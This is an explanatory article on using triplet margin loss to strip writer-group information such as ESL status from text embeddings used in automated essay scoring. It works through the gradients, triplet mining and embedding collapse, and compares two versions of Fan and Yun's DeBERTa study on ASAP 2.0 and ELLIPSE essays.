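# Triplet-loss training to remove group information from text embeddings while keeping quality signals

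## What is group information in a text embedding, and why remove it?

Automated essay scoring uses statistical models to predict the grade a human rater would give a piece of writing. Most current systems start with a language model that turns the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, from which a smaller model predicts the score. The same design can rank CVs or university applications. An embedding detailed enough to predict quality usually also lets someone predict things about the writer, such as first language or gender. Group information is whatever in the embedding makes that second prediction possible. Triplet-loss training is one proposed way to remove it. Developers retrain the language model on sets of three texts so that equally good texts from different groups have similar embeddings, while texts of different quality have dissimilar ones.

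### From an essay to a score

In this invented example, an ESL (English as a second language) writer submits a short essay: "School should start at nine. In the morning students are tired, and tired student learns nothing from first lesson. The bus company has agreed to the change." Two articles are missing, but human raters still give the essay 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The encoder turns this text into an embedding. In essay scoring it is usually BERT, which Google released in 2018, or a descendant such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa. The encoder splits the essay into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of layers then revises each vector using the others, so that the vector for "first" depends on the absence of "the" in front of it. Finally, the software pools the token vectors into one, for instance by averaging them. With the base-size DeBERTa,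 the result has 768 numbers. Most of these encoders accept at most 512 tokens (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026, *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches*), so unless developers work around the limit, the embedding leaves out the end of a long essay.

Nobody assigns a meaning to any of the 768 numbers. They come out of pretraining, in which the encoder learns to predict words in a large body of text. Ormerod and Kehat (2025), in *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*, described the usual conversion of such a model into a scorer: developers take off the final layer that predicts words and attach a new one, with random starting weights, that predicts scores. This new layer is the scoring head. In its simplest form it multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results:

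$$\hat{s} = b + w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_{768}h_{768}$$

Training adjusts the weights, and usually the encoder too, to bring the predicted score ŝ as close as possible to the raters' scores, typically by minimizing the average squared error.

### How a shortcut arises

Shrinking the embedding to two numbers makes it easier to see what can go wrong. Let *q* track how good an essay is, and let *m* equal 1 if articles are missing in the way typical of ESL writing and 0 if they are not. Suppose that in the training data native writers' essays average 0.6 and ESL writers' essays average 0.4. Suppose also that *q* is a poor instrument: within each group, half of its variation is noise. The head with the smallest average squared error is then

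$$\hat{s} = 0.3 + 0.5q - 0.1m$$

The school essay, with *q* = 0.9 and *m* = 1, gets 0.65, while a native writer's essay of the same quality gets 0.75. Both scores are too low, because any predictor that works from noisy evidence pulls extreme cases towards an average. But the head pulls the ESL essay towards a lower average. No rater in this example took marks off for *m*. It has weight only because it indicates the writer's group, which helps to predict the score.

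That is a shortcut, an easily detected cue that goes along with the right answer in the training data but isn't what the model is supposed to measure. Fan and Yun (2026) used this idea in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Grading Systems for ESL Learners* to explain their results after training DeBERTa on two collections of student essays. Among essays with high human scores, the model scored ESL writers about a tenth of the scale lower than native writers. It treated low-scoring ESL essays fairly, which the two-number example would not predict because its penalty is the same at every level. Part of the reason may be that the training data contain few excellent ESL essays, which would leave little to correct a model that has learned to associate ESL writing with lower scores.

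How much a scorer gains from using group information as a shortcut depends on the data. Plasencia-Calaña (2025), in *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring*, trained a classifier to predict the scores of US school essays from the writers' demographic attributes alone. On one essay question, its predictions agreed with the human scores at 0.81, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On two other questions, agreement was 0.02 or less. A scorer would therefore gain a great deal from detecting the writer's demographics on the first question, but almost nothing on the other two. The amount of data also matters, at least for short science answers. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, found no added distortion in scoring these answers once about 1,000 responses from English learners were available.

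Cues to the group overlap with cues to quality. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) summarises the rubric for New Zealand's national writing test, in which one of four elements is accuracy, covering tenses, plurals, pronouns and verb forms. Slips that are common in ESL writing should lower the score under such a rubric, but a further deduction on top of the one the raters made is hard to defend. A method that removed every trace of first language from the embedding would remove the unfair deduction along with some valid evidence about grammar.

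Errors of this size can decide outcomes. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that after the district requested rescoring of state tests from 59 students at one high school, 22 came back higher. Seven students went from failing to passing, and some of them no longer had to take remedial English. Nothing in that case points to group bias, but a deduction applied to only one group would repeatedly push its members below the pass mark. The same problem can arise in hiring and admissions. A CV screener trained on past recruiters' ratings can pick up the name of a women's college, just as the head above picked up missing articles, and an admissions essay may contain clues to its writer's gender. Applicants also compete for limited places, so a small deduction can matter even without a fixed pass mark.

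### Three aims that look alike

"Removing group information" can mean at least three things, and a method can achieve one while failing at another.

- **Unconditional removal:** nobody can predict the writer's group from the embedding better than by guessing.
- **Conditional removal:** among texts of equal quality, nobody can predict the group from the embedding better than by guessing.
- **Equal scoring:** equally good texts get equal scores on average, whoever wrote them. The embedding itself may contain anything.

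In the two-number example, setting the weight on *m* to zero is enough for equal scoring. But the embedding still contains *m*, so anyone with access to it can identify the ESL writers, and a new head trained on it later may start using *m* again. Deleting *m* from the embedding achieves conditional removal, and also equal scoring because no head can then use *m*. It does not achieve unconditional removal, because ESL essays have a lower average *q* in this example, so a low *q* still makes an ESL writer more likely.

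If essay quality differs between groups, an embedding that records quality accurately also reveals some group information. Suppose 60 percent of native speakers' essays and 30 percent of ESL essays are good, the groups are the same size, and the embedding records only "good" or "poor". Someone who guesses "native" for every good essay and "ESL" for every poor one will be right 65 percent of the time. To reduce that to 50 percent, the embedding would have to record good essays as equally common in both groups, which would mean recording the wrong quality for some essays.

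Unconditional removal therefore conflicts with accuracy wherever human scores differ between groups, which they often do. In Dong and Darr's figures for one question in New Zealand's 2026 test, human markers gave students in the group with fewer socioeconomic barriers 0.22 points more, on a scale from 0 to 4, than those in the group with more barriers. The machine's scores differed by 0.28. Equal scoring concerns roughly the extra 0.06, whereas unconditional removal would require the whole 0.28 difference to vanish. Agreement with human scores cannot show whether the human difference was fair.

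Fairness researchers have stricter versions of equal scoring, two of which Plasencia-Calaña set out for essays. Reduce the score to high or low. *Equal opportunity* then requires that students who deserve a high score are equally likely to get one in every group:

$$\Pr(\text{machine high} \mid \text{human high, native}) = \Pr(\text{machine high} \mid \text{human high, ESL})$$

*Equalized odds* adds the same requirement for students who do not deserve a high score, so that they are equally likely to get one by mistake, whatever their group.

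The available methods differ in which of these goals they serve. Adversarial methods train the encoder against a second network that tries to predict the group from the embedding, and projection methods remove the directions along which the groups differ. In their basic forms, both aim for unconditional removal, but if the adversary also receives the human score, the goal becomes conditional removal. Score-matched triplets also aim for conditional removal, because they pull together texts from different groups only when human raters gave them nearly the same score. Another kind of triplet uses a counterfactual rewrite, a copy of a text in which only the words that signal a group are changed. These triplets also aim for conditional removal, but their effect is narrower because training addresses only the kinds of words that the rewriter altered. Giving ESL essays more weight in training, or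 correcting the scores afterwards, aims only for equal scoring.

Fan and Yun objected to reweighting because it leaves the underlying representation uncorrected, which matters only if the goal is more than equal scoring. Their stated goal was to "remove demographic information from the decision boundary". Their triplets aim for conditional removal, but they judged fairness by the high-score gap, which measures equal scoring. A smaller gap can therefore benefit ESL writers without being evidence that the embedding no longer contains information about their first language.

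### How researchers measure accuracy, gaps and leakage

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) expresses how well machine and human scores agree:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

The numerator is the average squared difference between the machine's score and the human score for the same essay. The denominator is the same average if the machine's scores were shuffled randomly among the essays. Squaring makes a three-point disagreement count nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. If the observed average is 0.3 and the average expected by chance is 1.5, QWK is 1 − 0.3/1.5 = 0.80. On ASAP 2.0, a large public collection of US student essays, Ormerod and Kehat reported a QWK of 0.745 between human raters and 0.790 between DeBERTa and the human scores.

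A single figure for all essays can hide a gap between groups among high-scoring essays. Before any triplet training, Fan and Yun's scorer had a QWK of 0.79, and its average errors for native and ESL writers differed by only half a percent of the scale. But among essays that humans scored above 0.8, its average error was −0.01 for native writers and −0.11 for ESL writers. This difference, called the high-score gap, was 0.10, or about half a point on a scale from 1 to 6.

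Researchers find out what an embedding contains by training a probe, a classifier that takes embeddings as input while the encoder stays fixed. *Activations as Features* (2025) reports that linear probes, which compute weighted sums, predict essay scores well from the internal activations of large language models without fine-tuning the models. A probe trained to predict the writer's group instead of the score tests for group information. For example, it might predict the correct group for 90 of 100 essays that were not in its training data.

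Leakage is the amount by which that result exceeds guessing. Fan and Yun counted roughly 17,000 native and 2,600 ESL essays in ASAP 2.0, so calling every essay native would be right 87 percent of the time. An accuracy of 90 percent would therefore be a leak of three percentage points, compared with forty in a sample with equal numbers from each group. A test of conditional removal must also make this comparison among essays with the same human score.

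### Where encoder-based scorers are still in use

Large language models can now grade essays without a scoring head. Given a rubric and an essay, the model writes out a grade. *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most recent research with these models takes this approach, and that the result is sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to how software extracts the grade from the reply.

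Encoders are still used alongside them, most clearly in New Zealand. ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026) found that the national qualifications authority had built its pilot marker in-house on DeBERTa-v3-large, with a large language model as a safety check. The system then went into production and completed its first live marking run in 2026, according to ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Technical Review Report* (2026). In a sample weighted towards difficult cases, Dong and Darr measured a QWK of 0.87 between its total scores and those of human markers. In the United States, Gui (2025), in *Develop a Generic Essay Scorer for Practice Writing Tests of Statewide Assessments*, reached about 0.89 with DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT.

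The largest American programmes provide less direct evidence. In spring 2024, Texas scored 9.69 million responses with an engine from Cambium Assessment, and about 72 percent of them received only a machine score (Texas Education Agency, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*). Cambium has stated that its production scoring includes transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, but the Texas document describes the engine by the writing features it uses. In Massachusetts, a computer gives the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8 (Massachusetts DESE, *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, 2025), and Government Technology reported that New Jersey is adopting machine scoring from Cambium. "Automated scoring" in an official notice can refer to almost any kind of model, so these programmes show how common machine marking is but not how much of it uses encoders.

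Encoders are still used partly for their accuracy, though that reason is weakening. In Plasencia-Calaña's comparison, fine-tuned DeBERTa agreed with human raters better than GPT-4o-mini, prompted without examples, on all 15 essay questions. But GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the best models of 2026 are far stronger. Gradient-boosted trees on handcrafted text features beat both models on 14 of the 15 questions. Ormerod and Kehat fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and got a QWK of 0.792, practically the same as DeBERTa's 0.790 with 183 million.

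Cost and control probably matter more. Wang and colleagues named data privacy and security as ongoing concerns with generative models in educational assessment, and New Zealand's authority stresses that only it holds the data its marker processes. Triplet-loss training also requires retraining the encoder, which an institution can do if it runs its own but not if it sends essays to a commercial chatbot, because it has no access to that model's weights.

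## How does a triplet margin loss move texts in the embedding space?

An embedding of 768 numbers is a point in 768-dimensional space, and the distance between two points shows how differently the encoder represents two texts. Triplet-loss training changes these distances using three texts at a time. The anchor is the reference text, the positive should lie near it, and the negative should lie farther away. To remove group information, a developer might choose the ESL writer's school essay as the anchor, an equally good essay by a native writer as the positive, and a much weaker essay as the negative.

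The triplet margin loss is a penalty on the wrong arrangement of these three points:

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\ d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha\bigr)$$

A, P and N are the embeddings of the anchor, the positive and the negative, d is the distance between two embeddings, and α is the margin, a number above zero that the developer sets before training. If the positive and the negative are equally far from the anchor, the loss equals α. It falls as the positive moves closer to the anchor or the negative moves away, and it reaches zero once the negative is at least α farther from the anchor than the positive is. Widening that gap has no further effect, because the maximum keeps the loss from going below zero.

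The loss depends only on the difference between the anchor's distances to the positive and the negative. With α = 1, the loss is zero when the positive is at distance 5 and the negative is at distance 6, and also when they are at distances 0 and 1.

### The gradient on each point

The gradient of the loss at a point is the direction in which moving that point raises the loss fastest. Training takes a small step the opposite way. With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, moving A straight away from P increases d(A,P) by one unit for every unit moved, so the gradient of a distance is an arrow of length 1. Two such arrows are enough to describe everything that happens:

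$$u = \frac{A-P}{\lVert A-P\rVert}, \qquad v = \frac{A-N}{\lVert A-N\rVert}$$

As long as the loss is above zero, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = u - v, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial P} = -u, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial N} = v$$

Training subtracts these gradients, so the positive moves along u, straight towards the anchor, and the negative moves along −v, straight away from it. The anchor moves both towards the positive and away from the negative. Once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive by at least the margin, the loss is a constant zero, so all three gradients vanish and the triplet has no further effect.

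The pull on the positive and the push on the negative have length 1 however large or small the loss is. Wu, Manmatha and colleagues (2017) recommended plain distance over squared distance for this reason in *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning*. The anchor's gradient can have a different length, although they described the gradient on every embedding as having length 1. It has length 0 if the positive and the negative lie in the same direction from the anchor and length 2 if they lie in opposite directions.

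### One step, worked out

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the first for quality and the second for the writer's group. The anchor A = (6, 0) and the positive P = (6, 3) are equally good essays from different groups, while the negative N = (4, 0) is a weaker essay from the anchor's group. The positive is 3 units from the anchor and the negative is 2, so with a margin of α = 1 the loss is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2.

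Here u = (0, −1) and v = (1, 0). If the points can move freely, a step of size 0.25 has this effect:

| Point | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | (6, 0) | (−1, −1) | (6.25, 0.25) |
| Positive | (6, 3) | (0, 1) | (6, 2.75) |
| Negative | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | (3.75, 0) |

Both distances are now about 2.51, so the loss has dropped to 1. The gap in group between the two good essays has shrunk from 3 to 2.5, and the gap in quality between the good and weak ESL essays has grown from 2 to 2.5. As a small side effect, the two good essays now differ by 0.25 in quality, where before the step they had the same coordinate.

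A second step of the same size lowers the loss to about 0.005, and a third lowers it to zero. The third step moves the points almost as far as the first, because the pull and the push do not weaken as the loss shrinks. The points then stop moving, with the two good essays still about 1.6 units apart, mostly along the group axis.

### Why other texts move too

In real training, the optimizer (the program that carries out the training steps) moves the embeddings indirectly, by changing the encoder's weights. This also moves the embeddings of all other texts, including those that appear in no triplet.

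The simplest possible encoder shows how. Let it multiply a list of text features x, such as the rate of missing articles, by a matrix of weights W, so that the embedding is Wx. Write g for the gradient on each point and η for the step size. After one step, some other text T has moved by

$$\Delta h_T = -\eta\,\bigl[(x_A\cdot x_T)\,g_A + (x_P\cdot x_T)\,g_P + (x_N\cdot x_T)\,g_N\bigr]$$

The products in round brackets measure how many features T shares with each member of the triplet. An essay that resembles the anchor moves roughly as the anchor does. For small steps, the same formula holds for a deep encoder such as DeBERTa, except that the overlap depends on how similarly the two embeddings respond to a change in the weights. Training on some essays can therefore change the embedding of an essay written later.

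It is also why the arithmetic in the table is idealised. The three gradients always add up to zero, so if the three texts had identical features, the updates would cancel and the embeddings would not move. Texts that the encoder can barely tell apart are hard to separate, and a training step that helps one triplet can undo progress on another.

### Easy, semi-hard and hard negatives

Most triplets soon stop changing the encoder because their loss falls to zero. This happens when the negative is easy, meaning it is farther from the anchor than the positive is by at least the margin. A semi-hard negative is farther away than the positive, but by less than the margin. A hard negative is at least as close to the anchor as the positive is. The triplet in the table started with a hard negative, which became semi-hard after the second step and easy after the third.

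A thousand texts can form almost a billion ordered triplets, but a partly trained encoder already satisfies the margin on most of them, so they add nothing to the loss. Random sampling in a space with many dimensions can produce even more of these easy triplets. Wu and colleagues pointed out that if embeddings of length 1 are spread evenly in such a space, nearly all pairs are about √2, or 1.41, apart. With 768 dimensions, the standard deviation of these distances is under 0.03. If the positive is 0.8 from the anchor and the margin is 0.2, any negative more than 1.0 away is easy, which would include practically every random negative. Real essay embeddings are less evenly spread, so this is a limiting case.

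Developers therefore search for useful triplets, a process called mining. *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Hermans, Beyer and Leibe, 2017) measured the effect of mining on recognising the same pedestrian in footage from different cameras. With a margin of 0.2, random triplets gave a retrieval score of 41.7 out of 100. Mining hard triplets from a large part of the training set in a separate step raised the score to 61.4 but lengthened training from 7 hours to 20. With margins of 0.1 and 0.5, training with the same mining procedure got stuck, and the scores were only 16.6 and 32.0.

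Batch-hard mining worked best and took less computation. It draws a small random batch with several pictures of each person and, for every anchor, uses the farthest positive and the nearest negative in that batch. It scored 65.3 at a margin of 0.2 and about the same at 0.1 and 0.5. Because the batch is small, its hardest triplets are only moderately hard in the data as a whole. The hardest triplets in the full data set include many labelling errors and outliers. In a collection of essays, they would probably include many essays that a rater had misjudged.

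In *FaceNet* (2015), Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin chose semi-hard negatives from large batches of face photographs. According to Wu and colleagues, this approach eventually runs out of semi-hard negatives and progress stops. They instead sampled negatives evenly across the whole range of distances, and found that the choice of examples mattered at least as much as the choice of loss.

Mining can also take the group into account. Serna, Morales and colleagues (*SensitiveLoss*, 2020) trained face recognition models on semi-hard triplets balanced across demographic groups. In one version, the negative always came from the anchor's own group. With ResNet-50, a standard image network, this version cut the average error rate on a test set covering four ethnic groups from 5.0 to 3.6 percent and roughly halved its spread across the groups. The aim was equal accuracy across groups, and Serna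 and colleagues reported that the embeddings still contained ethnic information.

### How all texts can collapse to one point

Collapse happens when the encoder gives every text almost the same embedding. All distances are then close to zero, so every triplet has a loss of about α. A scoring head trained on such embeddings would give every essay the same score.

Hard negatives can cause collapse, especially when the loss uses squared distances, as in *FaceNet*. Such a loss pulls the positive with strength 2d(A,P) and pushes the negative with strength 2d(A,N). If the positive is 1 unit away and the negative 0.1, the pull is ten times as strong as the push. Wu and colleagues explained collapse by this imbalance, since a long run of such triplets draws all the embeddings together. Once collapse is complete, all the squared-distance gradients are zero, so training cannot recover.

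Unsquared distance keeps the pull toward the positive and the push away from the negative equally strong. Hermans and colleagues found it more stable in early trials, although they did not run a side-by-side comparison. When the anchor and the negative nearly coincide, however, a little noise is enough to make the direction of the push almost random.

Even successful training can pass through a phase that looks like collapse. In Hermans and colleagues' runs, the embeddings first drew together around their common centre, then moved past one another towards their own clusters, and finally spread out. When the margin was too large for the initial spread, the points got stuck in the middle and the run failed. The loss can stay flat while the encoder improves, because mining keeps replacing solved triplets with harder ones. Hermans and colleagues therefore advised also watching the distances between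 embeddings and the share of triplets with a loss above zero.

### What a margin means

How much separation a margin of 0.2 requires depends on the scale of the embeddings. With Euclidean distance and embeddings of any length, the encoder can meet a margin by scaling up all the embeddings. Suppose the positive is 2 units from the anchor and the negative 2.5, with a margin of 1. Doubling every embedding changes the distances to 4 and 5, and the loss drops to zero although the relative positions of the texts are the same.

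Cosine distance rules this out. It is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it ignores their lengths and always lies between 0 and 2. If developers scale all embeddings to length 1, the two measures are related by

$$\lVert A-P\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(A,P)$$

A margin on squared Euclidean distance is therefore equivalent to a margin half as large on cosine distance, so the 0.2 in *FaceNet* corresponds to 0.1. A margin on plain Euclidean distance has no fixed cosine equivalent, because a drop in cosine similarity from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.19 to the distance, while a drop from 0 to −0.1 adds only 0.07. Margins reported for different systems, including those for essay scoring, are comparable only if the distance and the scaling are the same.

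### Comparison with the softmax contrastive loss

The main alternative is a softmax contrastive loss, widely known as InfoNCE, a name from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It compares the positive with many negatives at once:

$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(A,P)/\tau}}{e^{s(A,P)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s(A,N_j)/\tau}}$$

Here s is a similarity, usually the cosine, and τ is a temperature that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability of picking the positive over the negatives. Each negative also has a probability of being picked, and the push on it is proportional to that probability, which can become tiny but never reaches zero.

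The table below compares the two losses with a single negative, τ = 0.1, and a triplet-loss cosine margin of 0.2. The first column is the positive's similarity to the anchor minus the negative's.

| Lead of the positive | Triplet loss: strength of push | InfoNCE: strength of push, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | full | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | full | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | none | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | none | 0.002 |

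*Dissecting Deep Metric Learning Losses for Image-Text Retrieval* (2022) shows that the margin loss gives each triplet a weight that is either constant or zero, whereas the softmax loss gives large weights to wrongly ordered triplets and small weights to correctly ordered ones. InfoNCE, a softmax loss, therefore concentrates on hard negatives without separate mining, and it keeps pulling positives closer and pushing negatives away after a margin loss would have stopped.

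A soft margin has a similar effect. It replaces the maximum with the smooth function ln(1 + eˣ), where x = d(A,P) − d(A,N). *Compact Network Training for Person ReID* (2019) recommends it because it keeps pulling positives closer after a hard margin would have stopped. Hermans and colleagues got nearly equal retrieval scores from the two versions, 65.8 and 65.3, but very different embeddings. The points kept drifting apart under the soft margin, while the distances stayed bounded under a margin of 0.2.

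*Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) derives the triplet loss, with a margin of 2τ, as an approximation to the softmax loss with one positive and one negative. The approximation is loose because the derivation assumes that the positive is already much more similar to the anchor than the negative is, and a triplet loss cut off at zero would usually be zero then.

The softmax loss has done better than the margin loss on image data. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), a linear probe scored 50.9 percent after training with a margin loss, 57.5 percent with semi-hard mining added, and 63.9 percent with the softmax loss. That experiment trained general-purpose embeddings without labels, so it is weak evidence about which loss removes group information better.

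Softmax losses usually treat the other texts in the batch as negatives. With scored essays, some of those texts will be as good as the anchor, and training will push them away from it unless the developer excludes them or counts them as extra positives, as *Supervised Contrastive Learning* does.

### Where the loss came from and who uses it now

The idea predates deep learning. *Distance Metric Learning for Large Margin Nearest Neighbor Classification* (Weinberger, Blitzer and Saul, 2005) sought to improve a classifier that labels each item by its nearest neighbours. The method learned a distance measure, equivalent to stretching and rotating the whole space, so that an item's neighbours shared its label and items with other labels stayed a margin away. Hermans and colleagues describe this loss as having two parts, one that pulled each item towards chosen neighbours, however close they already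 were, and one that pushed items with other labels beyond the margin. *FaceNet* used only the second part to train a deep network, so a positive can stay some distance from its anchor without adding to the loss.

Reimers and Gurevych (2019) applied the loss to BERT in *Sentence-BERT*. They used Euclidean distance, a margin of 1 and about 1.8 million triplets from Wikipedia. The anchor and the positive were sentences from the same section of an article, and the negative came from another section. On new articles, the model placed the positive closer than the negative 80 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for an earlier network trained with a triplet loss. For their general-purpose sentence embeddings, they instead trained a classifier on labelled sentence pairs.

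Recent work on matching jobs and candidates mostly prefers softmax losses, even where triplets are available. *Ontology-Aligned Embeddings for Data-Driven Labour Market Analytics* (Hihn, Dittrich and colleagues, 2025) built about 1.5 million triplets of German job titles, then trained on them with a softmax ranking loss. *Semantic Candidate—Job Matching* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) kept the triplet margin loss for evaluation and prototypes. It found that constructing reliable triplets on a large scale was harder than using the other CVs in a batch as negatives.

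The margin loss is still used for smaller tasks with clear labels. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) uses it to separate subjective from non-subjective arguments, drawing positives and negatives at random according to their label. Removing group information from essay embeddings is closer to this task than to large-scale search, because the developer already has the human scores and the writers' groups and can specify which two essays should end up close together.

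## What happened when score-matched triplets were used to grade essays?

Fan and Yun (2026) retrained DeBERTa-v3 on score-matched triplets and measured how it then graded strong ESL essays. Their paper first appeared on 26 January 2026 as *Mitigating Bias in Automated Grading Systems for ESL Learners*, and the version dated 3 November is titled *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*. The main result in both versions is that the high-score gap shrank by 39.9 percent, from 0.103 to 0.062. The versions differ on the number of triplets, which group supplied the anchors, and whether the scorer became more or less accurate.

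### The two essay collections

All the native writers come from ASAP 2.0, a corpus of about 25,000 argumentative essays that US secondary students wrote in response to source texts (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, 2025, *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality*). Fan and Yun counted roughly 17,000 of these essays as native and 2,600 as ESL. In *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ch'ng and Chua (2026) found that the English-learner field was empty for 1.8 percent of the essays.

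Each essay has a whole-number score from 1 to 6, and very few have high scores. *RubricWorld* (2026) gives counts for about 17,300 of the essays. The second column below shows each score rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 6 becomes 1.

| Score | On a 0 to 1 scale | Essays | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 1,252 | 7.2% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 4,723 | 27.3% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 6,280 | 36.3% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 3,926 | 22.7% |
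| 5 | 0.8 | 970 | 5.6% |
| 6 | 1.0 | 156 | 0.9% |

The high-score gap covers essays above 0.8, and a 5 converts to exactly 0.8 on this scale, so a strict cutoff would leave only the 6s. If ESL writers earned top scores as often as everyone else, their 2,600 essays would include about 170 with a 5 or a 6, but only about 23 with a 6. A test set that held only part of the collection would have even fewer. These are small samples for a headline measure. If the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average over 23 essays has a standard error of about 0.02, which is half the size of the improvement.

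The second collection, ELLIPSE, adds 6,482 essays, all by English learners. According to Crossley, Tian and colleagues in *The English Language Learner Insight, Proficiency and Skills Evaluation (ELLIPSE) Corpus*, the essays cover 29 topics, and students had 25 to 30 minutes to write without source texts. Two raters scored each essay from 1 to 5 for command of English, where 5 means "native-like facility", but did not score the quality of the argument. Raters agreed only moderately on the original 8,890 essays (a kappa of about 0.6), and Crossley and colleagues removed 2,408 that they could not score reliably.

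The comparison between groups is harder to interpret because the study's native essays all come from ASAP 2.0, while its ESL essays may come from either ASAP 2.0 or ELLIPSE. When a model underscores ESL essays, part of the difference may therefore come from the task, the rubric or the raters. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested a different kind of scorer on both collections, giving Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, the full rubrics. Its scores averaged 0.05 points below the human scores on ASAP 2.0 and 0.83 points below on ELLIPSE. These averages don't separate the effect of the writers being English learners from the effect of the change in task, rubric and raters.

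### One triplet from start to finish

Suppose the anchor is a native English writer's essay on driverless cars that raters gave a 5, or 0.8 on the rescaled range. The positive must come from the other group and score within 0.02 of the anchor, so an ESL essay with a 5 qualifies. The negative's score must differ from the anchor's by at least 0.20, so an essay with a 3, or 0.4, qualifies.

The encoder turns all three essays into embeddings. Suppose the ESL essay starts 7.0 units from the anchor and the weaker essay 6.5. Fan and Yun set the margin at 1.0, so the loss is 7.0 − 6.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. At this point the encoder places the native writer's good essay closer to the weaker essay than to the equally good ESL essay.

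Training changes the encoder to reduce the loss, but it does so through low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone. For a weight matrix W, the software learns two thin matrices and adds their product:

$$W' = W + BC$$

If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. With a rank of 8, chosen here for illustration, B is 768 by 8 and C is 8 by 768, so training adjusts only 12,288 numbers, about 2 percent as many. This saves computing resources and limits how far the encoder can depart from what it learned in pretraining.

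After many such steps on this triplet and thousands of others, the ESL essay might be 5.2 units from the anchor and the weaker essay 6.4. The loss formula then gives 5.2 − 6.4 + 1.0 = −0.2. Negative values count as zero, so the triplet stops affecting the encoder.

The old scoring head was fitted to the old embeddings, so Fan and Yun train a new one on the human scores. The triplet loss has no target score. It treats a negative one point away from the anchor the same as a negative four points away, and once both are beyond the margin, it does nothing to keep the essay with the larger score difference farther from the anchor. The new head has to recover the spacing of the scores from the information left in the retrained embeddings.

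### Which essays can be matched

Within ASAP 2.0, a tolerance of 0.02 matches only essays with the same score, because the nearest other score is 0.2 away. It also allows a negative to be just one point from the anchor. Raters often disagree by a point, so some of these negatives will be about as good as the positive.

Whether essays from ASAP 2.0 and ELLIPSE can be matched depends on which ELLIPSE scores are used. ELLIPSE's overall scores come in half points, which become steps of 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the lowest and highest scores are within 0.02 of an ASAP 2.0 score. For example, an ASAP 2.0 score of 3 (0.4) is 0.025 away from an ELLIPSE score of 2.5 (0.375). If overall scores were used, nearly all essays by native speakers would have to be matched with the 2,600 ESL essays in ASAP 2.0. ELLIPSE also has six separate scores for skills such as grammar and vocabulary. Averaging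 these gives steps of about 0.02, which would allow matches at every level but would pair essays scored on argument with essays scored on language.

In the January version, Fan and Yun built 17,161 triplets with only native anchors, or about one for each native essay. If all the positives came from ASAP 2.0, each ESL essay would appear in six to seven triplets on average. At the highest scores, the same 23 or so ESL essays would have to be the positives for about 150 native anchors. The encoder could meet the margin there partly by learning those particular essays, which would help other strong ESL writers less.

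The November version has about 34,000 triplets because it uses ESL essays as anchors too. In these added triplets, the ESL essay must be closer to an equally good native essay than to the negative essay. Suppose three essays lie on a line, with a good native essay at 0, an equally good ESL essay at 5 and a weak essay at 6. With the native essay as the anchor, the loss is 5 − 6 + 1 = 0, so this triplet produces no further training, even though the ESL essay is five times closer to the weak essay than to the good native one. With the ESL essay as the anchor and the same weak essay as the negative, the loss is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5.

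Native anchors do guarantee something. When the loss is zero, the triangle inequality puts the ESL essay at least one margin away from the weak essay:

$$d(P,N) \ge d(A,N) - d(A,P) \ge \alpha$$

A scoring head can give the ESL essay a high score only if the essay lies closer to good essays than to weak ones, and score-matched triplets do not guarantee this.

### Same gap, different accuracy

| | January version | November version |
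|---|---|---|
| Triplets | 17,161 | about 34,000 |
| Anchors | native only | both groups |
| High-score gap | 0.103 → 0.062 | 0.103 → 0.062 |
| QWK | 0.792 → 0.756 | 0.728 → 0.756 |
| Cut in the gap with native anchors only | 39.9% | 21.4% |

In the January version, making the scorer fairer lowered its QWK by 0.036. In the November version, QWK rose by 0.028, and the abstract presents the method as improving overall accuracy. The retrained scorer has the same QWK in both versions, but the figure for the scorer before retraining changed.

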